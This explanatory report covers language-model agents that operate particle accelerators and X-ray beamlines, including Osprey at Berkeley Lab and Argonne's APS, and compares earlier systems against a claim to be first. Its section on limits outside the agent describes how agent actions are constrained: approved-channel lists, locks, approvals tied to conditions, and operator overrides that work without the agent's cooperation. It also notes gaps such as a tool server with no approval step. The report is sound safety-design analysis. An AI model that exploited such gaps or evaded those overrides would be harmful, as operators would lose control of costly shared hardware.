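Seven national laboratories founded MOAT in 2025: Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson Lab, Oak Ridge and SLAC. It started as a seed project within the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme to speed up research with AI. Accelerators are custom machines, so laboratories seldom share the software that runs them. In a Fermilab article, Thorsten Hellert, who created Osprey, says each laboratory would usually have developed its own prototype. In February 2026, Berkeley Lab reported that MOAT's researchers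 were instead adapting the ALS system for general use and testing it at several facilities. They wanted to put Osprey in control rooms at all seven laboratories.

MOAT also plans to build digital twins, computer models that take in data from a real accelerator and let operators test a change before making it. Later versions of the software would help design new machines. On its website, MOAT describes these plans as a technical direction "rather than a finished product stack".

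The project won a larger, second-phase award on 8 October 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it, under the new name MOAT-Core, among 12 projects that share $159 million. ("Super Intelligence" is the department's term for AI in general, not for machines that surpass people.)

The announcement doesn't give MOAT-Core's share, but an equal split would be $13.25 million. According to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*, a guide for applicants, each second-phase award could be between $6 million and $15 million over three years. For awards within those limits to total $159 million, at least eight of the 12 projects must have received more than $10 million each. MOAT-Core was therefore probably among them, but its award could be as low as $6 million.

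The award enlarges the project to 16 partner institutions, according to Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost*. This is not a count of accelerators that run Osprey. Each second-phase team had to include at least one company. The partners plan to install Osprey at more accelerators, connect it to digital twins and use it to help run the upgraded ALS.

### Installed, tested or in routine use

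The Department of Energy describes Osprey as "installed at eight facilities" on a page about the challenges facing accelerators. Neither the department nor Berkeley Lab names the eight in these statements. They may belong to fewer than eight laboratories, since one laboratory can operate several accelerators.

"Installed" could mean that operators use Osprey on every shift, or only that a computer on the site can search old data with it. The department goes on to list what Osprey will do "once fully deployed", so it evidently doesn't consider the work finished. The evidence for individual facilities varies a great deal:

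| Laboratory | Accelerator | Installed | Tested | In routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | ALS | Yes, in the control room | Yes, including the insertion-device scan | Available to operators, but the ring has no beam until January 2027 |
| Argonne | Advanced Photon Source | Yes | Yes, on old data, new measurements and the injector | Partly: staff can repeat at least one survey on request |
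| Fermilab | FAST/IOTA | Unclear | Planned as of spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Brookhaven, Jefferson Lab, Oak Ridge, SLAC | Not named | Planned as of January 2026, since then unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Fermilab's FAST/IOTA is a test facility for accelerator technology, so an error there should disrupt fewer people than one at a busy light source. In the spring, Fermilab still described MOAT's AI systems as in the early stages of development.

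The department's page also describes Jefferson Lab's use of AI to predict faults and SLAC's work connecting agents to its control systems. The page doesn't link either effort to Osprey, so neither is evidence that Osprey is in use at those labs.

Fermilab credits Osprey with accelerating "specific tasks by a factor of 100", and the department promises it will handle operators' queries more than 100 times faster. Neither gives a new measurement. The ALS team's hundredfold estimate was for preparing one experiment, so it is weak evidence of how quickly Osprey would answer an ordinary query at another laboratory.

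### Osprey at the Advanced Photon Source

The most detailed account of Osprey's use outside Berkeley Lab comes from Argonne's Advanced Photon Source (APS), a synchrotron near Chicago. In their September 2026 paper, Du and colleagues describe three groups of applications on the storage ring and the injector, the chain of smaller accelerators that supplies the ring with electrons.

In the first group, the agent analyses archived data. In one survey, it looked for unreliable beam position monitors. When the small computers that connect these monitors to EPICS fail to respond in time, the monitors drop out of orbit feedback, the automatic system that holds the beam on its path. The agent counted each unit's failures in two years of data, separated brief glitches from real faults, and identified the worst units so that staff could repair them in the next maintenance period.

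An expert checked the procedure, which mattered because the ranking depends on how the agent distinguishes a glitch from a fault. The team saved the procedure as a skill, a reusable set of instructions for the agent, so staff can now repeat the survey without working out the method again.

In the second group, the agent collects new data for diagnosis. The APS ring is about 1.1 kilometres around, so the electrons pass each position monitor roughly 270,000 times a second. The facility can't continuously archive readings at that rate, so it captures them only when someone asks.

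Staff used the agent to look for the source of a 60 Hz wobble in the beam. Mains electricity in the United States alternates at 60 Hz, so the magnets' power supplies were a likely source. The agent set up and triggered the measurement, then searched the recorded currents for a 60 Hz component. It found that one family of magnets shared a common pattern and that one power supply had a much stronger signal than similar supplies.

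Staff have scheduled that supply for inspection, which will help test the diagnosis. A strong 60 Hz current doesn't prove that the supply causes the wobble, because the magnet it powers may have little effect on the beam. Staff could test the link more directly by reducing the supply's ripple and measuring whether the beam steadies.

The agent also helped assess a new fast orbit feedback system, which the APS had switched on in two sectors of the ring. It compared the beam's motion under similar conditions before and after the system was switched on, and found what Du and colleagues call a "clear improvement", although they don't give its size. A comparison with sectors that still lacked the system would help rule out the possibility that something else had steadied the whole beam.

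The third group involves actuation, which means changing the hardware. The agent measures the beam's emittance at the electron gun and elsewhere in the injector. In a common version of this measurement, software steps the strength k of a focusing magnet and records the beam size σ at a screen a distance L away. The squared beam size follows a parabola:

σ² = A(k − k₀)² + C

Here k₀ is the strength that gives the smallest beam, C is the square of that smallest size, and A describes how quickly the beam grows on either side. If the magnet is short compared with L, the emittance is:

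ε = √(A × C) / L²

At the APS, a program that staff had already validated runs the scan. The agent chooses its configuration, starts it and returns the fitted values with diagnostic plots. An expert can then check the plots to see whether the points follow the fitted curve.

Osprey also lets an agent write its own control logic and change setpoints directly, as the Accelerator Assistant did at the ALS. Du and colleagues consider an existing routine more robust wherever one is available. The APS currently limits actuation to well-defined measurements such as the injector scan. Experience there therefore supports using an agent to select and run trusted procedures, but adds little evidence about letting an agent devise a new scan on a storage ring.

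Du and colleagues give examples of the agent doing useful work on a second accelerator, but they report no times, error rates or success rates for these applications.

### Why an accelerator is harder to divide

At a beamline, developers can limit an agent to one instrument's motors and detectors, with tools and approval rules specific to that instrument. The APS accelerator has no such boundaries, since a single control system covers a few million channels and every beamline depends on the same electron beam.

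Argonne therefore limits what the agent can change instead of trying to isolate part of the machine. Most of the deployment is read-only. Where the agent can write, the software checks that the channel is on an approved list and that the new value is within that channel's limits.

Such a list can't catch every harmful combination. For example, operators can shift the beam at one beamline with a local orbit bump, in which several corrector magnets push the beam aside and then back onto its usual path. If one magnet fails to change, the beam doesn't return to that path and the disturbance continues around the ring, even though every setpoint could still be within its own limits. Du and colleagues would eventually like beamline users to make these bumps themselves through an agent, which would require checking the magnets as a group.

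Simultaneous actions are also harder to control, because the accelerator has no single queue like Bluesky's at a beamline and Osprey doesn't yet resolve conflicts between agents. The APS has some protection because its "run-control" PVs mark hardware that one automated process is changing and prevent another from starting. Du and colleagues also recommend adding guards to the agent software, because one agent may issue several commands in parallel.

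They also recommend a common lock for each protected piece of equipment. Only the program holding the lock could change the equipment, and other requests would wait or fail. The lock would record its owner, expire safely if the program holding it crashed, and let an operator revoke it. It would have to cover agents, control screens, notebooks and scripts, since a lock that applied only to agents wouldn't stop a person's script from moving the same magnet.

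### Limits outside the agent

Du and colleagues also want limits that hold regardless of how the language model behaves. Besides limiting a motor's range and speed, firmware or the control system should limit acceleration, exposure and the rate of commands, and block forbidden combinations of states. Where that isn't possible, ordinary code in the agent's tools should enforce the limits. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware.

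Operators must also be able to override the agent immediately, even after approving an action. An operator might approve a sensible script for a scan that makes hundreds of changes, then notice the beam drifting halfway through. The override has to work without the agent's cooperation, so it can't depend on the model reading a message that asks it to stop. Du and colleagues add that a system shouldn't report an action as cancelled until the software running it confirms the cancellation.

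An approval should apply to a particular device, a particular change and the conditions at the time. The software should check those conditions again just before it acts. For example, if an operator approves a magnet scan and the beam is lost before the scan starts, the approval should no longer count. Agents that keep notes between sessions pose a related risk, because they could treat a record that someone approved a similar action last week as permission to repeat it.

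Du and colleagues also advise running agent-written code under an account with few privileges and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. Logs should record who made each request, what the tool received and returned, and whether an operator intervened. Staff should review a new skill before using it and be able to restore an earlier version. Skills that can move hardware need an extra review.

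Argonne's BAIT MCP connects agents to the Bluesky queues at APS beamlines. Its developers deliberately left out an approval step. They expect the agent software to ask the operator, so that each tool doesn't need its own approval rules. But if someone connects an agent that doesn't ask, a command to move a device takes effect immediately. The queue refuses the command if a measurement is running, but it doesn't check whether a person approved it.

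These recommendations go beyond what Osprey does at the APS. Osprey filters commands, checks limits and authorisation, and verifies its logs before a request reaches the hardware, but it doesn't provide the common lock. Du and colleagues also don't report a test in which they deliberately gave an agent bad commands and counted how many got through. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on a simulated control system.

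They are somewhat encouraged that Osprey's developers and Argonne's beamline teams arrived at similar designs independently, but the two groups weren't entirely separate. Five of the Argonne authors helped write the report of Hellert's January 2026 workshop, and that report recommended much of the same design.

### "Plug Osprey into a new facility"

In Berkeley Lab's article about the October award, Hellert says, "You can plug Osprey into a new facility and it works." Osprey's use at the APS partly supports this, since it now does useful work on a second large accelerator and MOAT's developers didn't have to build a new system. A connector layer translates requests to read, write or find a signal into commands for the local control system, so a facility doesn't have to use EPICS.

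A facility still has work to do after connecting Osprey to its control system. Du and colleagues say that the work put into links to control systems, operating procedures and local knowledge lasts, while the language models and agents that use those links change every few weeks or months. At the APS, an expert had to check the survey of position monitors before it became a skill. The injector measurement relied on an existing routine. Someone also had to decide which channels the agent could change and by how much.

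A new facility would face similar work before it could trust Osprey with hardware. It would also need a way to find the right signals, which took the ALS team two attempts because its signal names were inconsistent. If a facility has poor descriptions or no validated routines, Osprey may start without trouble but be of little help during a fault.

The claim would be more nearly true if accelerators shared a software standard, as dozens of Argonne's beamlines do. Those beamlines use the same software template to describe their equipment, so a single tool server, BAIT MCP, can work with all of them. Du and colleagues write that this standardisation makes integrating each beamline "a one-time cost". Accelerators have no equivalent standard, and each laboratory has built its controls around a different machine.

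Hellert acknowledges in the same interview that making a platform work at several facilities is "a big software engineering task". MOAT seems to have done much of the shared engineering, leaving each facility to add its own knowledge and limits. Neither Argonne nor Berkeley Lab reports how many weeks of staff time that takes, which would be more useful to a laboratory considering Osprey than the number of places that have installed it.

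The January workshop proposed running the same workflow at several sites, with each site supplying its own tools through a shared registry. This would be a good test of Hellert's claim, and participants thought it could happen within 12 to 18 months. The claim would look strong if the workflow needed only new settings at each site, but it would apply mainly to installation if local experts had to rewrite most of the workflow.

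### The January workshop

About 100 people registered for the workshop, most from US national laboratories and some from European facilities. Reichel, who wrote about it for the ALS, says the organisers' questions for the discussion groups included where agents fail, what safe autonomy looks like in each field and what evidence would convince people that agents work. The participants published their answers in *Agentic AI for User Facilities* on 21 April.

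They described types of failure rather than particular incidents. Language models may invent scientific references and present them confidently. Agents also lack knowledge that experts have never written down, such as what a sensor's name means or how to recover from an unusual fault. Visiting scientists with little training may have to supervise an agent at night, when fewer staff are available.

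The participants considered the loss of manual skills the most serious long-term risk. If operators stop diagnosing faults themselves, they may be slow to recover when the automation fails. Staff turnover makes this worse. Some facilities lose 20% of their staff each year, and if everyone were equally likely to leave, only about half of those who knew the older methods would remain after three years. The participants recommended regular drills and wanted facilities to treat manual competence as an operating requirement.

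They also warned that trust in agents could collapse after one prominent failure. Developers therefore have a practical reason to begin with read-only work, since people would forgive an agent for a bad graph more easily than for losing the beam.

They agreed on a "co-pilot" model of safe autonomy, in which agents can read data by default but need a person's approval to change anything important. An agent should have no more rights than the user it works for, and at a beamline those rights should end when the user's allotted time does. The systems that protect the hardware should remain separate from the AI.

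The Department of Energy goes further, saying on its page about accelerators that Osprey will support everything up to "fully autonomous operations", including automatic recovery from faults. The co-pilot model could be a first step towards that, but the workshop participants rated accelerators' current readiness for agents as low and wanted proof that agents were reliable before giving them control.

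The workshop also recommended strictly separating planning from execution. But the general-purpose agent software it advised adopting from industry, as Osprey's developers did in their redesign, doesn't require a complete plan before the agent first acts. To follow both recommendations, a facility has to add its own rule that the agent must finish a plan and get it approved before changing the machine.

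The participants wanted evidence from demonstrations that others could reproduce and that scientists in the field had judged. These would often begin in simulation and then move to real instruments. The participants also wanted reviewers to be able to replay what an agent did and distinguish facts it had retrieved from text it had generated. For accelerators, they wanted to see less downtime, faster recovery from faults and proof that the AI couldn't interfere with hardware protection.

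They also argued that facilities would adopt agents only if the gains were roughly tenfold. They cited two systems at Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron in England. One cut the time needed to adjust a mirror from a day to about 10 minutes, and the other scans crystals with about 98% accuracy. Both show that automation can produce large gains, but neither shows that a language-model agent can do the same, because the mirror system used Bayesian optimisation and the crystal system uses image recognition.

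The ALS experiment meets the tenfold standard only if the preparation estimate is right and the hour-long scan is excluded. The APS applications haven't yet been shown to meet it because Du and colleagues don't compare them with manual work.

Reduced downtime would be more persuasive evidence, but it is hard to measure. If a light source has about 50 faults a year, chance alone would typically change that number by about seven, so a 10% drop, or five faults, wouldn't stand out in one year. Measuring the time needed to diagnose each fault might show a benefit sooner. The APS could also count how often the repaired position monitors drop out of orbit feedback and compare the total with the two years of failures the agent has already surveyed.

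## Other AI agents for accelerators and X-ray instruments

Hellert and colleagues call the Accelerator Assistant the first language-model agent to run multi-stage physics experiments autonomously on a production synchrotron. Other groups had connected language models to accelerators and X-ray beamlines before, and some of those systems had moved real equipment. Whether the claim is right depends on what the earlier systems did and which machines they did it on.

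### GAIA at a research accelerator

*GAIA* (Mayet, 2024) described an early system from the German laboratory DESY, a "General AI Assistant" for the operators of ARES, a linear accelerator that DESY uses for research and development. The assistant ran Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available language model, on a single NVIDIA A100 processor. It followed the ReAct pattern, taking one action at a time. Its tools could search the logbook, summarise meetings, read values from the machine, message a human expert, and write and run Python code.

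Mayet published five examples, and most only retrieved information. In one, an operator asked whether colleagues had found a new parking position for a positioning stage, and GAIA found the answer in that day's logbook. One example involved changing the machine. The operator asked GAIA to cycle two magnets and post the result to the logbook. Cycling a magnet means running its current up and down in a set pattern so that hysteresis in the iron doesn't affect the next setting.

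GAIA wrote a short script and asked whether to run it. The published exchange ends there, so it doesn't show whether any magnet's current changed. The script would also have posted a fixed message that the magnets "are now cycled", rather than a measured result.

The script relied on a library of ready-made actions, such as cycling a magnet. Mayet argued that such a library leaves less room for mistakes, and the agent at ALS beamline 5.3.1 later used a similar approach. Mayet gave no success rate, but reported that GAIA could be slow when it had many tools and that small changes to a request sometimes changed the outcome substantially. Those problems arose with a 2023 model, and current models use tools far more reliably.

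GAIA also influenced the work at Berkeley Lab. Hellert and colleagues thank Mayet for sharing insights from a "pioneering" prototype that guided their early work on agents.

### Language models against established tuning methods

Another DESY group tested whether a language model could tune an accelerator by choosing the magnet settings itself. *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language* (Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler, 2025) compared 14 models with established methods. The preprint appeared in May 2024, so the models are now old.

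The task came from a section of ARES with five magnets. Three quadrupoles focus the beam, and two other magnets steer it. The aim is to give the beam a chosen position μ and size σ, both horizontally and vertically, on a screen at the end of the section. The error is the average distance from the four targets, which carry a prime here:

E = (|μₓ − μₓ′| + |μᵧ − μᵧ′| + |σₓ − σₓ′| + |σᵧ − σᵧ′|) / 4

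This is difficult because a quadrupole also steers any beam that passes off-centre. Operators usually don't know exactly how far each magnet is misaligned or the properties of the incoming beam.

In each round, the language model received a task description and a list of earlier settings and results, then proposed five new magnet settings. Software tried them in a simulator called Cheetah, added the result to the list and prompted the model again, for up to 50 rounds. The tests changed no real magnets, although the abstract refers to a "nonlinear real-world objective".

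Kaiser and colleagues used three versions of the task, with different targets, misalignments, incoming beams and starting settings. They ran each version three times, which gave nine runs for every combination of model and prompt. They wrote four prompts:

- The Tuning Prompt described the accelerator and the goal.
- The Explained Prompt added what each magnet does to the beam.
- The Chain-of-Thought Prompt also asked the model to reason before answering.
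- The Optimisation Prompt didn't mention an accelerator and asked the model to minimise a function with five inputs.

To limit costs, the researchers tested three models with all four prompts and the other 11 with only two, making 34 combinations.

They compared these with three established methods, Bayesian optimisation, extremum seeking and reinforcement learning-trained optimisation. Other researchers had used Bayesian optimisation to align X-ray optics. Extremum seeking makes small, repeated changes to the settings and follows the direction of improvement. Reinforcement learning-trained optimisation uses a neural network already trained on this kind of task.

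| Method | Average final error | Change from the start | Average error during the run, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning-trained optimisation | 16 µm | −99% | 3% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 µm | −93% | 31% |
| Extremum seeking | 457 µm | −71% | 35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Optimisation Prompt | 962 µm | −50% | 67% |
| Gemma 2B, Chain-of-Thought Prompt | 955 µm | −40% | 87% |
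| Doing nothing | 1,967 µm | 0% | 100% |
| Random search | 7,677 µm | +487% | 647% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Explained Prompt | 11,593 µm | +397% | 292% |
| Mistral 7B, Optimisation Prompt | 19,653 µm | +803% | 1,574% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the best language model overall, halved the error. Bayesian optimisation's final error was about a tenth of GPT-4 Turbo's, and the trained neural network's was about a sixtieth. The network's error was smaller than the screen's measurement accuracy of 20 micrometres, so on a real machine there would have been almost nothing left for it to correct.

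Kaiser and colleagues counted a run as successful if the error fell by at least 40 micrometres, which is only 2% of the average starting error. The three combinations that succeeded in all nine runs each used an OpenAI model with the Optimisation Prompt. Of the 34 combinations, 18 met at least one of the study's criteria, the weakest of which required success in all three runs of a single version of the task. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that language models could tune an accelerator but weren't yet competitive with the established methods.

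GPT-4 Turbo produced the best results with a prompt that did not mention the accelerator, so it was probably following patterns in the numbers and making little use of physics. Other models did better with a prompt that described the accelerator, but nine runs are too few to establish small differences. Gemma 2B, one of the smallest models, finished with almost the same average error as GPT-4 Turbo, and both models' results varied by more than 700 micrometres between runs.

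The failures matter more to anyone planning to try this on a real machine. Some combinations left the beam several times further from its target than if nobody had touched the magnets. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real beam could hit the wall of the pipe.

Cost was a smaller obstacle. In April 2024, a run cost about $0.74 with GPT-4 Turbo and the Optimisation Prompt, and $5.35 with GPT-4 and the Explained Prompt, the most expensive combination. The European XFEL, an X-ray laser at DESY, spent 1,920 hours on tuning in 2023, so a few dollars would be worth paying if the method worked well. But Bayesian optimisation worked better and needed only a laptop.

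### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with newer models. Kaiser and colleagues expected progress because models with better scores on general benchmarks tended to tune better, although the correlation was moderate at most (0.55). Today's models are far more capable than any of the 14, so the 2024 scores are a poor guide to what they could do. Newer studies of related tasks have had mixed results.

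*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026) compared LLMs with classical algorithms at choosing settings for training a small language model. The classical algorithms consistently did better when both searched the same fixed range of settings. Letting the LLM edit the training code directly narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Combining language models with Bayesian optimisation looks more promising. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* tested this with five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The combination beat Bayesian optimisation alone on a hydrogen-production problem with ten variables and a simulated game of pétanque with seven. Most of the advantage came early, when the language model's suggestions gave the search a better starting point. Kaiser and colleagues had suggested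 a similar approach for accelerators, in which a language model would help decide what to tune and which algorithm to use.

A language model can also improve the tuning procedure itself. In *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026), agents worked on a procedure for capturing the beam in the new accumulator ring at the ALS, again in simulation. This task suits current models, which are very good at writing code, but it differs from picking five magnet settings, so the results can't be compared directly.

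The established methods have also improved. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) started with Bayesian optimisation and then switched to extremum seeking, which makes gentler changes and can follow a machine as it drifts. On the real accelerator at Los Alamos, the combination cut beam losses at the end of the linac by about 25%. New tests of language models should compare them with this kind of method.

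### Moving real equipment at beamlines

Language models had moved real X-ray equipment before the ALS experiment, but at beamlines. In December 2023, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory described the Context-Aware Language Model for Science (CALMS), which answers questions from a facility's documents and can operate instruments. According to Argonne's *AI Agents Assist Scientists at Facilities*, a user asked CALMS to position a diffractometer, an instrument that measures the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays. CALMS looked up the material in a database, calculated the motor positions and moved the instrument.

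The calculation rests on Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the distance between layers of atoms in the crystal, and θ is the angle at which the layers reflect strongly. For the widest-spaced reflecting layers in silicon, d is 3.14 ångströms, so X-rays with a wavelength of 1.24 ångströms reflect strongly at about 11.4°. CALMS linked a look-up, a calculation and a movement at a working synchrotron, the APS. But the demonstration only prepared the instrument and didn't include taking or analysing a measurement.

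VISION, which Shray Mathur and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory first described in December 2024, let a scientist control an experiment by voice. It consists of modules called "cogs". Du and colleagues write that the demonstration took place at the Complex Materials Scattering beamline of NSLS-II, Brookhaven's synchrotron, but they don't give an error rate or a comparison with ordinary controls. Hellert and colleagues describe VISION as a beamline prototype.

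The system most comparable to the ALS's came from Argonne. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to operate an X-ray nanoprobe and a robotic station for making materials. Their preprint appeared at the start of September 2025, about three weeks before Berkeley Lab's. The agents could store experts' corrections and retrieve them for later tasks. According to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *CALMS*, the system asks a person for approval before carrying out multi-step workflows. The Accelerator Assistant worked under much the same arrangement.

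### Choosing where to measure next

Argonne's more recent microscope agents can look at an image and decide where to measure. Du and colleagues describe an example at beamline 26-ID, a nanoprobe that scans a sample through a very small X-ray spot. The user had overview images of a patterned device with a diagonal boundary running across it, and asked the agent to start a fine scan around the boundary's centre. The agent found the boundary in the images and fitted a straight line to it:

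y = −2045 − 0.58x

The agent placed the centre at about x = 1000 and y = −2624, which agrees with the equation to within rounding, and sent one command for a fine scan there. The command started an existing routine, so the agent didn't have to control the motors and detector step by step.

The user chose the target, and the agent worked out the coordinates. Du and colleagues present this as one representative exchange, without reporting a success rate or how close the agent's coordinates were to the point an expert would have picked.

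MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) describes a trial, first reported on 5 October 2026, in which an Argonne agent used live X-ray images of a semiconductor chip to decide where to scan next until it found the boundary between two regions of the chip. The images came from ptychography, in which an X-ray beam illuminates overlapping spots and software combines the scattering patterns into a detailed picture. Reconstruction is normally slow, so the team used an AI model called PtychoFM to produce images during the scan. Segment Anything Model 3, a vision model from Meta, then identified the features in each image.

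The agent could make routine adjustments alone and ask a person for help when the risk or uncertainty was high. Argonne's account doesn't compare the agent with an experienced operator or give a success rate for different chips. The trial may overlap with the example at 26-ID, since both involved ptychography, Meta's vision model and a boundary on a patterned device. Without more detail, they shouldn't count as two independent successes.

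Antipov (2026), a news article about this trial, is headlined *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа* ("AI takes the controls of an X-ray microscope for the first time"). This claim to be first is also doubtful, because Vriza and colleagues had described agents operating Argonne's nanoprobe a year earlier.

The microscope agents did something that the Accelerator Assistant didn't do in its published experiment. In a specified scan, someone fixes every position, or a rule for calculating it, before the first reading. In an adaptive experiment, each new position depends on the readings so far:

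xₙ₊₁ = f(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)

Here x is a place to measure, y is the result there, and f is the method of choosing.

Adaptive measurement is older than language models. One method, Bayesian optimisation, needs a number to improve, such as the brightness of a signal. An agent that can interpret images can instead start from a description such as "the boundary between these two regions", which a visiting scientist can give without writing a formula.

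If a small feature lies somewhere in a square 100 micrometres across, scanning the whole square in steps of 0.1 micrometres takes a million points. A coarse scan in steps of 2 micrometres takes 2,500, and a scan in 0.1-micrometre steps of a 5-micrometre square around the feature takes another 2,500. Together, the two scans take one two-hundredth as many points and spare the sample most of the X-ray dose.

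However, a wrong choice leaves a gap in the data. If the coarse scan misses a defect, the agent won't measure it closely, whereas a full scan would have recorded it. These measurements also can't show how common a defect is across the whole chip, because the agent picks areas for being interesting.

Adaptive scans also need a different kind of approval, because an operator can't review their positions in advance as they can with a fixed scan. The user could instead approve an area, a maximum dose and a number of scans, and let the agent choose positions within those limits. This kind of approval is easier to accept at a microscope, where a bad choice affects only one team, than on a storage ring, so the ALS team had good reason to begin with a fixed scan.

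In a long search, the agent also has to remember what the user wanted. At Argonne's Bionanoprobe, an agent that looks for regions worth scanning keeps a short record of the user's aim, the current settings and the last ten events. It can restart from this record and skip finished scans. But Du and colleagues warn that the agent can't use anything the record leaves out when it makes later decisions.

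The chip trial belongs to SYNAPS-I, an ALS-led project that aims to analyse X-ray and neutron images while an experiment is still running. Its other members are Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes a demonstration at NSLS-II in which software picked out interesting regions of a complex sample and scanned them in detail without human intervention. Tech Briefs' *Real-Time Nanoscale Imaging Could Accelerate Defense-Critical Materials Research* reports that the project speeds up analysis more than 100-fold, a figure unrelated to the ALS estimate of preparation time.

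### What the claim to be first depends on

The table compares the Accelerator Assistant with the systems that came before it.

| System | First described | Machine | Task | Real hardware moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALMS | December 2023 | Diffractometer at the APS | Look up a material, calculate positions, move motors | Yes |
| GAIA | 2024 | ARES, a research linac | Answer questions, write and run control scripts | Not shown in the published example |
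| Kaiser and colleagues | 2024 | Simulated section of ARES | Tune five magnets | No |
| VISION | December 2024 | Scattering beamline at NSLS-II | Run an experiment by voice | Yes |
| Vriza and colleagues | September 2025 | X-ray nanoprobe at Argonne | Run workflows of several steps | Yes |
| Accelerator Assistant | September 2025 | ALS storage ring | Find signals, retrieve data, scan magnets, plot results | Yes |

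The distinction between an accelerator and a beamline matters most. CALMS, VISION and the agents of Vriza and colleagues all worked at production synchrotrons, but they controlled instruments that use the X-rays, not the ring that produces them. Hellert and colleagues' abstract refers only to a "production synchrotron light source", which many readers would take to include its beamlines. Their conclusion adds the words "storage ring", which narrows the claim and makes it much easier to defend.

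They go too far in the other direction in their introduction, where they write that reports of autonomous, multi-stage operation in production at large user facilities "are still outstanding". The claim also covers beamlines, and it was still in the January 2026 text, four months after Vriza and colleagues posted their preprint. It could be right only under a stricter definition of "autonomous" or "production", but the ALS system also needed a person's approval.

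The Accelerator Assistant is used in production, unlike Mayet's GAIA, which could already combine information from several tools and write control scripts for a research accelerator. It also carries out multistage experiments on a real machine, whereas the study by Kaiser and colleagues did not involve several stages and used a simulator. Hellert and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as roadmaps or "single-task demonstrations". That is a little unfair to GAIA, which handled several kinds of task, although Mayet didn't publish a completed experiment.

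The claim has to be limited to language models because a neural network had been adjusting magnets at the ALS during users' experiments since 2023. The word "synchrotron" matters less than the other qualifiers, because none of these earlier systems had completed a multi-stage experiment on a production accelerator of any type.

Among published systems, the Accelerator Assistant appears to be the first language-model agent to complete a multi-stage experiment on the storage ring of a working light source. Staff in another control room may have used a similar agent without publishing the results.
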